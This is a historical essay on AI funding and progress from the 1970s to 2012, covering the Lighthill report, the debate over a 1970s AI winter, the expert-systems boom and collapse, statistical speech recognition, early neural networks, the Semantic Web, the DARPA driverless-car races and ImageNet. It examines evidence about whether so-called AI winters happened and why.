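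Heilmeier ended a speech-understanding programme. None of its systems could respond in real time or handle a large enough vocabulary, and Nilsson thinks Heilmeier was probably right to regard the work as basic research that belonged elsewhere. SRI also lost its funding for the robot Shakey.

But DARPA kept funding AI, including programs that answered English questions about naval databases and one that interpreted underwater sound. In 1976 it began a programme on automatic image analysis that was planned for five years and lasted more than twenty. Support moved away from researchers who wanted to study intelligence in general, and often went to those who could offer the military something specific.

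### The Lighthill report

The break was sharper in Britain. Brian Flowers, who chaired the Science Research Council, asked Lighthill for a review to help the council decide on requests for AI funding. Lighthill was best known for his work on fluid dynamics, and McCarthy's *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* points out that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with AI. He described his report as a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion.

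Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed characters or working out the structure of molecules. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B was the "bridge" between them, which he also called "building robots". It covered programs and machines that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job or explaining a biological fact.

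Lighthill found respectable if disappointing progress in advanced automation (A) and computer-based study of the nervous system (C), and very little in the robot research meant to connect them (B). He argued that programs did well only when their designers had supplied a great deal of human knowledge about the particular problem. The best chess programs played like members of an English county club, and most of their skill came from rules that people had written for judging positions. He concluded that a general-purpose problem solver was "as remote as ever". Since B held the field together, he expected AI to split up, with each part joining the subject it was useful to.

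His judgement of general methods was sound and fits SHRDLU's failure to scale. Some of his views on particular tasks were too pessimistic. For example, he thought the recognition of handwritten characters was "completely out of reach", but by 1996 banks could buy machines that read handwritten digits on cheques.

The scientists who replied to Lighthill were divided. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, objected to the definition of B. He thought the letter should stand for "basic" research, with its own aim of finding the general principles behind intelligent behaviour. He doubted that work in A and C could flourish without that research. McCarthy wrote that anyone who took the three categories seriously would find that most AI researchers "lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately". But Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, basically agreed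 with Lighthill's conclusions.

Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) draws on Lighthill's private papers to give two reasons for the report's conclusions. Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems, which made him unsympathetic to category B before he had read anything about it. The council had also given the supposedly independent review a preliminary steer, which the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) describes as "quite a strong steer".

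Haigh goes further, arguing that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in Britain. Edinburgh had been pressing for an expensive American computer, so the council had a financial reason to want a sceptical review. But the council could have steered Lighthill without having set out to cut Edinburgh's funding, and his own convictions could have led him to the same result anyway. Agar also found that Michie himself had drawn a very similar map for the council some years before, with two large areas and a bridge between them, and concludes that Lighthill must have got his categories from it.

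As a result, Michie's robot project, Freddy, ended. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government also stopped supporting AI research at all but two universities. The loss of confidence lasted almost a decade. Some work continued even at Edinburgh, where Fernando Pereira and David Warren began work in 1979 on a program that answered complicated English questions about geography.

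If Agar is right, the report is poor evidence that AI had stopped advancing around 1973. The council had doubts about the spending before Lighthill began, so the cuts that followed reflect those doubts as well as his findings.

### Was there a winter from 1974 to 1980?

Popular accounts combine these events into a single collapse. An archived encyclopaedia article, *AI winter*, lists two major winters, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993. Haigh thinks the idea of the earlier winter comes more from online summaries than from scholarly history, and he set out to check it against figures.

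Membership of SIGART, the AI interest group, roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973 and nearly tripled between 1973 and 1978. It grew by about 19% a year before the Lighthill report and about 23% a year after it. The computing society SIGART belonged to grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, so AI was also becoming a larger part of computing. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English books through the 1970s. Its growth paused only in the mid-1960s, which most histories treat as a golden age.

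Other evidence also suggests that the field grew during the 1970s. The first large international AI conference drew about 600 people in 1969, and the 1977 conference in the series had nearly 1,000 registrants. New research groups started at universities including Toronto, Rochester and Texas, and publishers released seven AI textbooks between 1971 and 1977.

This is good evidence that interest in AI did not collapse, as it would have in an AI winter, but much weaker evidence about anything else. Joining a society is easy, and a member could be a student or a curious programmer. Computer science was also expanding: American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in it in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later. Some of SIGART's growth would probably have happened without new enthusiasm for AI. A count of printed phrases also includes books attacking AI as well as books promoting it. By one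 measure of prestige, the field declined. After Newell and Simon shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, in 1975, no AI researcher received it until 1994.

The more serious gap in Haigh's evidence is funding. Haigh suggests that the winter seems real because it hit the most visible laboratories, whose members gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. This is plausible, but those laboratories had also received most of the world's AI funding, so cuts there could have reduced the total substantially even while membership boomed elsewhere.

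The best evidence against a general funding winter comes from *Boomtimes*, a chapter of Nilsson's (2009) history that covers roughly 1975 to 1985. He holds that the promise of applications sustained overall funding from government and industry, despite the Mansfield Amendment and the Lighthill report. He had reason to remember the decade as a bad one, because he had worked at SRI, which lost its robot funding. However, his boom includes the excitement over expert systems in the early 1980s, so strong funding late in the period could hide weak funding at its start.

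People who remember a difficult period also disagree about when it happened. The textbook that Muehlhauser quotes dates the "dose of reality" to 1966–1973. But Danny Hillis, who later designed supercomputers, found MIT's AI laboratory in "explosive growth" when he visited as a first-year student in 1974. By the time he joined it a few years later, the problems looked harder because methods that had worked in simple demonstrations were failing on larger tasks.

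Several local winters fit this evidence better than one general winter. American machine translation had one after 1966 and British AI after 1973, while a few elite American laboratories lost much of their freedom to do basic research in the mid-1970s. Yearly totals of AI grants could still show that the American cuts were deeper than Nilsson remembers. But interest kept growing throughout, and Haigh uses the term "AI winter" only for the late 1980s, when interest and funding fell together.

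## The rise and collapse of expert systems in the 1980s

After general search failed, many researchers in the 1970s turned from reasoning methods to ways of collecting and storing knowledge. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had studied under Herbert Simon, collected knowledge from specialists. His first system, Dendral, used laboratory measurements to suggest the structures of chemical compounds, and his group's later program Mycin diagnosed blood infections. Expert systems like these became an industry in the 1980s. Interest and money rose together for several years and then fell, making this the clearest full cycle in the history of AI.

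### How an expert system works

A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist and wrote down what the specialist knew as if-then rules. A program called an inference engine then applied the rules to a list of facts about a case. The engineer ran test cases, traced each mistake through the rules that led to it, and asked the specialist what to change. The engine contained nothing about the subject, so other people could reuse it. Feigenbaum's group removed the medical rules from Mycin and kept the rest as Emycin, a "shell" that could hold rules from another field.

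Three simplified rules for completing a computer order show how the engine works:

1. If the order has a disk drive but no controller for it, add a controller.
2. If a controller has no place yet and a cabinet has a free slot, put the controller in the slot.
3. If a disk drive has no cable and its controller is in place, add a cable between them.

Suppose a customer orders a disk drive and a cabinet with one free slot. At first only rule 1 applies, because there is no controller to place or connect. Once the engine has added a controller to the list of facts, rule 2 applies. Once it has put the controller in its slot, rule 3 applies. Then no rule applies, and the engine stops with a complete order, although nobody specified the sequence of steps.

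But if the cabinet is full, the engine adds a controller and stops, because no rule covers a controller that doesn't fit. A specialist who saw the result would point out that the order needs a second cabinet, and the engineer would write a fourth rule. Much of the work of building an expert system was finding such gaps.

### XCON at Digital Equipment

The most famous expert system belonged to Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer. DEC let customers choose from about 400 components for its VAX computers, so most orders were one of a kind, and about a fifth were incomplete. Employees checked each order and drew up a plan for assembling it. DEC had tried and failed several times to automate this job with conventional programs.

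John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed using rules. The manager responsible at DEC was not convinced enough to pay, so McDermott started with a prototype. He recalls in *The Formative Years* that it had about 250 rules, took three months to build and handled simple orders correctly. He then showed DEC's experts its output for harder orders and fixed whatever they criticised. By September 1979 it had about 750 rules, because special situations had required twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

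Carnegie Mellon called the program R1, and DEC called it XCON. It had 772 rules in June 1980, according to *R1* (McDermott, 1980). Of these, 480 concerned configuration, and histories often give that number as the program's starting total. The rest held general knowledge that the program needed to use the configuration rules. Many rules were very detailed. One, which the University of Auckland paraphrases in English, helps decide whether a particular disc can go into a cabinet.

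A typical order had 90 components, and XCON applied about 1,000 rules to it in two and a half minutes. About three rules could follow each rule, so trying every sequence would have been impractical. But the rules had such specific conditions that any rule that applied was nearly always a correct next step, and the program rarely had to go back. XCON avoided a combinatorial explosion of possible sequences because DEC's experts knew what to do at almost every point.

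In late 1979 six experts checked XCON's plans for 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. DEC then expected it to get at least 90% of orders right before long. But between May and December 1980, factory staff reported problems with about 40% of orders. These were split fairly evenly among five types of cause, only two of which were wrong or missing rules, which suggests that the rules were at fault in roughly 16% of orders. McDermott's explanation was that XCON had been tried on only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. XCON later improved, and by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*.

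DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM. Middlesex University puts XCON's savings at $25 million. DEC also sold computers and software for AI, so it had a reason to quote a high figure. By 1989 it employed 59 technical staff to maintain its internal expert systems. If each cost $150,000 a year in pay and overheads, the staff cost about $9 million a year, so the systems probably paid for themselves even on the lower estimate.

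### Companies and governments join in

Other companies wanted the same result. According to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, DEC had 40 expert systems in use by 1988, and the chemical company DuPont had 100, with 500 more in development. By its account, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, though this includes robots, vision systems and specialised hardware. Peter Hart, who had helped create the A* search method and then started an expert-systems company, recalled that a new company seemed to form every week.

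Governments became involved in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan announced in 1981 to build intelligent computers that people could use in ordinary language. Feigenbaum campaigned to present the project as a major economic threat to the United States and called for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". He co-founded three companies in the field, so he stood to gain from the spending he recommended.

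The campaign worked, and in 1983 DARPA started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which cost about $1 billion over ten years. By 1985 it had spent $100 million on 92 projects at 60 institutions. The money paid for chips and faster computers as well as AI. American companies formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). Britain's Alvey programme restored funding that the government had cut after the Lighthill report, and Europe set up a programme called ESPRIT.

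Strategic Computing was based on the assumption that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision were ready for large-scale use and mainly needed better hardware. Researchers disagreed about whether there had been any recent breakthrough. Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, an AI researcher at Yale, argued in Fortune in 1984 that expert systems mostly used 20-year-old programming techniques, which cheaper computers had made practical. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University thought the discovery that knowledge matters so much was a real break with the past, but he complained that people believed they could do anything by running more rules on faster machines.

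XCON did a job that DEC's earlier programs could not, which is evidence of a real advance, but only on one kind of task. Muehlhauser finds that the excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about narrow, commercially useful programs, and much less about human-level AI. Investors could therefore be disappointed even though hardly anyone had promised them human-level AI.

### The 1984 panel

Chandrasekaran made his complaint at the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), on a panel about whether expectations had risen too high. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) gives the transcript. Drew McDermott of Yale moderated, and John McDermott, who built XCON, was also on the panel.

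Drew McDermott described a worst case for the next five years. Strategic Computing would collapse as "autonomous vehicles fail to roll". The Fifth Generation would make no progress, and Japan's government would immediately get out of computing. Every start-up would fail, large companies would lose interest, AI funding would disappear, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", echoing "nuclear winter", the global cooling that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. He did not think even a milder version was very likely, but he wanted researchers to guard against it.

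Schank said that large companies were setting up AI groups faster than universities could train people, and that some members had done little more than read a book on the subject. He said that when these groups produced less than expected, company presidents might complain to senior defence officials that their companies had wasted millions on AI.

John McDermott disagreed. He thought customers would learn the technology's limits and keep paying for it, as long as a reasonable share of systems turned out to be useful. Someone in the audience then asked for examples of successful systems other than XCON. McDermott named several, but he could not say how regularly the ones outside DEC were used or how much money they saved.

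Ronald Ohlander of DARPA expected a shake-out among AI companies, but he thought government funding would hold up and probably increase.

### Why the market collapsed

The most basic problem was maintenance. Polit, a DEC employee, wrote in *R1 And Beyond* that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. XCON had grown to 2,500 rules by then. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reports that it had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 12 rules every working day. Feigenbaum had claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional. This may be true of a fixed body of knowledge, but DEC's products kept changing.

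The three rules for completing an order show why changes were hard. Suppose the company starts selling a disk drive with a built-in controller. Rule 1 now adds an unnecessary controller. If an engineer then changes rule 1 to skip these drives, rule 3 never connects them, because it applies only when a separate controller is in place. With thousands of rules, an engineer could not easily foresee such effects. DEC eventually created a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting XCON in it.

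DEC could afford this because XCON saved so much. DuPont's 100 systems together saved an estimated $10 million a year, an average of $100,000 each. At the assumed cost of $150,000 a person, that would not have covered a full-time maintainer for each system. Small systems could still be worthwhile if they needed little maintenance, but few companies had a task as valuable as DEC's.

Expert systems were also brittle, meaning they often failed on cases their rules did not cover. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, point out that a typical system focused on a single task and often contained no explicit statement of the limits of its knowledge. A program with rules only for infections, for example, may have no way to recognise that a patient has some other illness. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, traces the problem to the interviews with specialists, who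 did not mention the common sense they relied on because they were not aware of using it.

Douglas Lenat, who had worked on programs that make discoveries, set out to encode an encyclopaedia's worth of everyday knowledge in Cyc, his project at the MCC consortium. The program was then supposed to learn the rest by reading. Lenat estimated that this would take about 2,000 person-years. Haigh credits Cyc with 400 researchers and more than $500 million from MCC, though figures that large may describe the whole consortium. The project moved to a private company in 1994 and has since grown to 30 million rules. Cyc did not go on to learn from books as planned, perhaps partly because nobody could make so much knowledge consistent.

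Staff were also scarce. The first people DEC assigned to maintain XCON's rules needed about three months to become proficient in its programming language. The company later set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Other companies had bought software to replace scarce experts, but had to hire specialists to maintain it who were even harder to find and whose wages the boom had driven up.

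Many developers used McCarthy's language Lisp, and two companies that came out of MIT sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run it. These machines had an advantage only while ordinary computers ran Lisp badly. If a Lisp machine was four times as fast as an ordinary computer, and ordinary computers doubled in speed every two years, its lead would disappear in four years unless the manufacturer kept redesigning the machine. But manufacturers of ordinary computers could spread their design costs over far more customers.

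Companies could also stop using Lisp once a system was finished. In 1980 XCON took about 15 minutes per order on a VAX, using an engine written in Lisp. Tests indicated that an engine written in BLISS, another programming language, would take about a minute and a half. A company that could get a tenfold gain on a computer it already owned had little reason to buy one built to run Lisp, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987.

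Government support also weakened in 1987. At the end of the year, DARPA abandoned its flagship project, an autonomous land vehicle meant to show that vision, planning and expert systems could work together. Jacob Schwartz, who had taken over the agency's computing office that year, cut AI funding deeply because he did not think AI was the next technology to take off. Reagan-era budget cuts also contributed, so the reduction did not only reflect doubts about the research.

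### How bad the winter was

Events went in the direction of Drew McDermott's worst case but were less severe. DARPA gave up its vehicle and turned towards high-performance computing, but its speech-recognition work went well, and the Navlab vehicle project it had funded at Carnegie Mellon became a basis for later self-driving vehicles. The Fifth Generation fell short of its aims, though Japan's government did not immediately leave computing. The expert-systems industry shrank drastically, but some companies survived. Researchers and companies did rename their work. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised not to use "artificial intelligence" on her job applications.

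Ohlander was right about the shake-out but wrong about the funding. Schank's explanation fits the evidence best, because disappointing results inside companies caused much of the collapse.

Attendance at AI conferences followed the rise and fall of expert systems. About 800 researchers attended the first AAAI conference in 1980, according to Mazzetti, Tenenbaum and colleagues in *AAAI-86*. *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits* reports some 5,100 attendees and 110 exhibitors in 1986, so attendance had grown by about 36% a year. The 1986 conference received 817 papers, about twice as many as in 1984 (Kehler, Rosenschein and colleagues, 1986). Combined attendance at AI conferences then fell until about 1999.

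These figures probably overstate the loss of researchers, since many people in the exhibition halls had come to buy or sell and had no reason to return after the market collapsed. Buchanan (2005), in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI*, credits the expert-systems boom with raising attendance enough to bring the society substantial income.

In the late 1980s, the phrase "expert systems" appeared in English books as often as "artificial intelligence". Both declined steeply in the 1990s, and by 2010 "artificial intelligence" appeared less than a third as often as at its peak. No AI researcher won the Turing Award between 1995 and 2010. In *Whither AI*, Grosz (2005) recalls continuing concern in 1993–95 about an AI winter, several years after the collapse.

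The winter was severe for the American and British AI business and for research that depended on the same enthusiasm, but it did not stop the field. AI became a more established university subject, and a 1991 model curriculum included AI and robotics as one of ten areas that every computer science student should cover. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Statistical methods also advanced, often under other names.

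### Why databases lasted

Haigh points out that relational databases, which store information in linked tables, began like expert systems as bold ideas that many people thought impractical. Researchers built impressive prototypes of both, start-ups with close university ties sold them, and work on both earned Turing Awards. Yet relational databases became standard in large organisations, and Oracle, which sells them, became one of the world's most successful businesses. University origins, ambitious claims and a rush of start-ups are therefore not enough to explain why expert systems failed.

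Haigh's explanation is that most companies struggled to build the skills they needed to use expert-system software well. Databases need trained staff too, but much of the data entry is routine. A clerk can add a customer's address without working out how it will affect the others. Anyone who added a rule to XCON first had to get it from a specialist, then consider which other rules it might trigger or block. A company could also use the same database software and skills for payroll, stock and sales. It could reuse an expert-system shell as well, but each new task needed new rules.

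A single comparison cannot rule out other causes, and databases also had the advantage of doing something every large company already needed. Still, it suggests that expert systems' weak point was the cost of putting knowledge into rules and keeping it up to date. The inference engine worked, and the business succeeded where the knowledge was valuable enough to justify that cost, as at DEC.

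## Progress under other names, and the revival of the 2000s

Some researchers avoided much of the effort of writing and maintaining rules by having programs use recorded examples to estimate what they needed. They did much of this work outside the AI community and under other names, but it produced some of the most useful programs of the AI winter.

### Counting words at IBM

Jelinek (2009) recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* that IBM began its main speech-recognition project in 1972 because it feared its customers would one day have all the computing power they needed. Somebody had suggested that recognising speech would require much more.

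Frederick Jelinek, who soon took over the group, had trained in information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over noisy channels. His group treated speech as a message of this kind. The speaker has a sentence in mind, the voice and microphone distort it, and the computer has to find the most likely original sentence.

The computer first labeled each hundredth of a second of a recording with one of 200 symbols, each representing a kind of sound. It then searched for the words *W* with the highest value of P(*A*|*W*) × P(*W*), where *A* is the string of symbols. P(*A*|*W*) is the probability that someone saying *W* would produce those sounds, and P(*W*) is the probability that someone would say *W* at all.

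Suppose a recording fits "nail the letter" twice as well as "mail the letter", but people dictating office correspondence say "mail the letter" 50 times as often. "Mail" is then 25 times as likely to be correct, and the computer can calculate this without any information about what the words mean.

A hidden Markov model supplied the first probability. It represents a word as a chain of states that roughly correspond to the successive parts of its sounds. At each step the model stays in its current state or moves on, which allows for slow and fast speakers. It also produces a sound symbol, with a probability that depends on the state. The states are "hidden" because the computer observes only the symbols. The model calculates the probability that the word would have produced a given string of symbols. IBM set the model's probabilities from recordings of people reading known sentences, so nobody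 had to write rules for how each word sounds.

For the second probability, IBM counted three-word sequences in a large body of text. If "mail the" occurs 200 times and "mail the letter" 30 times, the model gives "letter" a 15% chance of following "mail the". But a vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion three-word sequences, and 100 million words of text contains less than a tenth of 1% of them. Any sequence missing from the text would get a probability of zero, and the computer would never recognise it. IBM therefore also used the counts for pairs and single words, which are less informative but far less often zero.

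Adding text filled more of the gaps, while improving a grammar required a linguist to write rules that worked together. Thomas Haigh recounts in *Communications of the ACM* that IBM found 100 million words in legal documents it had transcribed while defending itself in antitrust cases. Jelinek's group had expected grammar to help too, but one linguist promised to "just make a little grammar" and never did, and adding information about parts of speech didn't improve the predictions. The group came to believe that "There's no data like more data", a slogan quoted in the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Signal Symbol Measure Model*.

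The slogan was a little too strong. IBM still relied on a pronunciation dictionary, and *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates* describes a test in which the estimated frequencies of some words had not stabilized even after a billion words of text.

Many experts thought the approach was mistaken. John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, who had chaired the ALPAC committee on machine translation, wrote in a 1969 letter that a general speech typewriter was impossible without a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. Liberman (2010) says in the obituary *Fred Jelinek* that the letter stopped most American work on the general problem. In 1988 a reviewer rejected IBM's first paper on statistical translation with the comment "The crude force of computers is not science." Bob Moore, a language researcher quoted in Google Research's *Remembering Fred Jelinek*,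 heard Jelinek speak in 1984 and was sure the idea "could not possibly be useful".

The linguists had a good argument, because a word in English can depend on another many words earlier, and a three-word window misses this. But *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) explains that people can use a hidden Markov model without believing that language works the way the model describes. The model is an approximation that only has to rank the right words above the wrong ones.

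### Steady gains during the winter

IBM's 1984 system recognised more than 94% of the words in its 5,000-word vocabulary, according to *Real-Time, Isolated-Word, Speech Recognition System for Dictation Transcription* (1984). Speakers had to pause between words. Haigh writes that a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence, but both the 1984 paper and Jelinek describe the system as running in real time. In *Experiments with the Tangora 20,000 Word Speech Recognizer* (1987), Averbuch, Bahl and colleagues reported a version with four times the vocabulary that ran on a personal computer with added signal processors.

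Simpler systems were already saving money. In 1992, in the middle of the AI winter, the telephone company AT&T introduced one that handled collect calls and other calls that had needed an operator. *Statistical Methods for the Recognition and Understanding of Speech* (Rabiner and Juang, 2004) reports that it eliminated about 6,600 jobs and saved around $300 million a year. That is more than seven times what DEC said it saved with XCON and a related system.

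Speech research also kept its government funding. In 1986 Charles Wayne of DARPA started a programme in which every group used the same training recordings and took the same test. Researchers complained that it felt like kindergarten. But the scores gave DARPA proof of gradual progress, which Liberman thinks justified stable funding for decades. Jacob Schwartz of DARPA was cutting AI funding, but when Jelinek asked him in 1987 for a large national collection of language data, he immediately told Wayne to organise it.

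The National Institute of Standards and Technology ran many of the tests. On radio and television news, the best system got 27% of words wrong in a 1995 pilot, according to *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*. The lowest error rate fell to 16.2% in 1997 and 13.5% in 1998, Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues (1998) report in *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results*. The recordings changed from year to year, so these comparisons are approximate.

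Speed improved too. The most accurate system in 1998 needed about 2,000 hours of computing for each hour of speech. Another system needed only about ten hours and got 16.1% of words wrong, roughly matching the best result from 1997. Liberman concludes that small improvements to the algorithms had made speech recognition and translation quite workable by 2010 "without any major breakthroughs".

### How a network learned to read cheques

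Neural networks also learned from examples. Backpropagation, used to train networks with extra layers, works back from the error at the output to calculate how much a small change in each connection would affect that error.

The smallest case is a chain of two connections with strengths of 0.5 and 0.4, where each connection multiplies the signal by its strength. An input of 1 becomes 0.5 at the middle unit and 0.2 at the output. If the right answer is 1, the output is 0.8 too low. A small increase in the second strength raises the output by 0.5 times as much, because the signal reaching that connection is 0.5. A small increase in the first strength raises the output by only 0.4 times as much, because its effect passes through the second connection, which multiplies it by 0.4. If the program changes each strength by a tenth of the error times that strength's effect on the output, the strengths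 become 0.532 and 0.44, and the output rises to about 0.234. After many such changes, the output gets close to 1.

The backward pass finds the effect of every connection at once. A digit-reading network developed at Bell Labs had about 60,000 adjustable strengths, and measuring their effects by changing them one at a time would have taken about 60,000 runs for each example.

The Bell Labs researchers, including Yann LeCun, trained their early convolutional networks on handwritten ZIP codes from the US Postal Service. A convolutional network applies the same small detectors across the whole image, so a detector that learns to spot a curve in one corner can spot it anywhere, and the network has far fewer connection strengths to learn.

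In a test on business cheques, the reading system read 82% of the amounts correctly and 1% incorrectly, and left the other 17% for a person. It could be useful well before it matched a human reader, because it could set aside uncertain readings. NCR's machines were soon reading millions of cheques a day, but neural networks remained a minority interest until the 2010s.

### The Semantic Web

Symbolic AI had another wave in the 2000s, though few people called it AI. In 2001 Tim Berners-Lee, who had invented the World Wide Web, and two co-authors proposed a "Semantic Web" on which pages would carry labels that programs could interpret. A clinic's page might state in a standard format that someone is a dentist and has a free appointment on Tuesday. A program called a software agent could check this against the user's calendar and book the appointment. Shared vocabularies would define terms such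 as "dentist", and rules would let the agent draw conclusions from them.

DARPA and the European Union funded the work. *Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) found that mentions of the Semantic Web in English books rose steeply after 2001, peaked between 2005 and 2010, and then declined. The paper says that funding also surged, but its figures cover only publications.

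Enthusiasm for agents had begun earlier. A 1996 survey of the field warned that companies not investing in agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". Three years later, its author co-wrote an article admitting that expectations had been too high. Google Scholar returns about 6,300 results for "software agents" from 1995–99, 16,700 from 2005–09 and 15,400 from 2015–19. These counts look like a long plateau in research, with no sign of an AI winter.

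Pitkäranta and Hyvönen blame the reliance on logic, the lack of good language processing, and the complexity of the more advanced labelling languages. The Semantic Web also had a similar problem to expert systems, because people had to agree on the vocabularies and label their pages correctly. The simpler parts lasted. Search engines still use labels on web pages, and large companies keep networks of linked facts called knowledge graphs.

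The two researchers also examined sixteen published diagrams of AI's history. The diagrams generally showed the years from 1995 to 2010 as a winter, and none mentioned the Semantic Web or software agents.

### Two races in the desert

In March 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle could finish a 142-mile desert course fastest. None finished, and the vehicle that went farthest, Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm, got stuck after about 7 miles. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a different course of 132 miles. Stanford's Stanley won in just under seven hours, and Sandstorm came second.

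Much of the change was in how the vehicles interpreted sensor data. Stanley had laser scanners on its roof, and when the car bounced, a tiny error in its estimated tilt could make flat ground look like a wall. In tests, a simple method mistook about an eighth of the drivable ground for obstacles. The Stanford team replaced it with one that allowed for the uncertainty in each measurement, and tuned it by having a person drive the car and counting the ground they drove over as drivable. False alarms fell to well under one in a thousand.

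The lasers could detect safe ground only about 25 metres ahead, which was not far enough for high speed. The software therefore learned the colour of that ground and searched the camera picture for similar ground farther away, relearning the colour as the road changed. Like IBM's speech group, the Stanford team used probabilities estimated from data where earlier programmers might have written rules.

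The contest made the improvement look more sudden than it was, because one serious failure ended a run. If a vehicle fails at random once every 10 miles on average, its chance of completing 132 miles is about two in a million. If it is ten times more reliable, failing once every 100 miles, its chance is about 27%.

The teams had earlier work to build on, though a tenfold gain in nineteen months would still be fast. In 1995, a Carnegie Mellon vehicle had steered itself for about 98% of a trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while people worked the accelerator and brakes. In 2007, six vehicles finished a DARPA course with traffic and junctions. Some of the engineers later joined Google's self-driving car project.

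### Deeper networks and ImageNet

Backpropagation could in principle train a network with many layers, but the error signal often faded as it passed back through them. If each layer reduces the signal to a quarter of its size, only about a millionth is left after ten layers, and the early layers hardly learn.

In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues in Toronto published a way around the difficulty of training deep networks. They first trained one layer at a time on unlabeled pictures. The first layer learned features from which it could roughly reconstruct the picture, the second learned features of the first layer's output, and so on. They then used the correct labels to adjust the whole network. On a standard test of handwritten digits, their method got 1.25% wrong, compared with 1.4% for the leading rival method. The gain was small, but it helped persuade researchers that deep networks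 were worth another try.

Graphics processors mattered more in the end. Manufacturers had designed these chips for video games, which require the same simple calculation for many points on a screen at once. Neural networks also repeat a simple calculation across many connections. In 2009 a Stanford team reported using graphics processors to train some deep networks up to 70 times faster.

Large networks also needed many examples. Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, began collecting pictures from the web for a dataset called ImageNet and paid online workers to check what each one showed. From 2010, an annual contest used about 1.2 million of these pictures, sorted into 1,000 categories, to train programs. A program could make five guesses for each test picture, and the contest counted an error if none was right.

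The winning error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, cut it to 15.3%, while the runner-up had 26.2%. The drop of 10.5 points equalled more than four years of progress at the earlier rate of 2.4 points a year, although two contests are a poor basis for estimating a trend.

AlexNet had about 60 million adjustable connection strengths, a thousand times as many as the Bell Labs digit network. Its designers trained it for five or six days on two graphics cards sold for gaming. They trained all the layers at once, instead of one at a time as Hinton had in 2006, and used units that pass positive signals on unchanged, so the error signal faded less.

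### The AI effect

People often stop calling a task AI once a machine can do it. The historian Pamela McCorduck and others noticed this pattern, known as the AI effect. A popular version is "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Chess and reading printed text both seemed to require intelligence until programs did them well, and then many people regarded the programs as ordinary software.

This can be reasonable. Deep Blue's chess victory showed that a machine could win by searching very large numbers of positions, so people could sensibly conclude that chess was a weaker test of general intelligence than they had thought. But the program's chess ability was real, and a history of capability should include it.

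Researchers and companies also had practical reasons to drop the name "artificial intelligence". Ora Lassila, who co-wrote the 2001 Semantic Web proposal, has suggested that his colleagues avoided it because people viewed it negatively. Neural-network researchers generally preferred "machine learning". By the early 2000s iRobot, founded by Rodney Brooks and his students, had sold millions of robot vacuum cleaners, which most buyers probably saw as household appliances.

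As a result, slow periods look emptier than they were. A history that includes only work labelled "AI" omits AT&T's call system and most of the progress in speech recognition. Once the label is popular again, it can also exaggerate growth. IBM had not classed Jelinek's speech research as AI, but it marketed its quiz-playing system Watson as AI in 2011. After 2012 companies increasingly marketed machine learning as AI too, so part of the field's apparent growth came from relabelling.

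### A burst or a slow climb

Most of the ideas behind the revival were old by 2012. Backpropagation had been well known since 1986, and Bell Labs had been training convolutional networks since the late 1980s. In 2010 Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Lugano, Switzerland, used backpropagation to train an ordinary deep network on a graphics processor. The network misread 0.35% of the digits in a standard handwriting test, less than a third of the error rate of Hinton's 2006 method. The group mainly added a larger network, faster computing and many slightly distorted copies of the training images. This suggests that the revival was largely the visible result of more than twenty years of gains in data, hardware and technique.

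Even so, progress on some tasks was abrupt. Haigh cites the journalist Cade Metz's account of a 2009 summer project at Microsoft, in which Hinton and two students applied neural networks to speech. Within months they matched a system the company had worked on for over a decade. But Huang and colleagues explain that the new speech systems replaced one part of the hidden Markov system with a deep network, and could reuse decades of other speech technology directly.

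A record score also doesn't reflect progress by methods that are still behind, so neural networks could improve for years while another method held the record. If nobody enters a strong network in the contest until it is well ahead, the record then jumps. This probably explains some of the jump in 2012, since few computer-vision researchers had been working with neural networks. But recent progress also contributed, because ImageNet had existed for only three years and a network of AlexNet's size would have been very hard to train much earlier.

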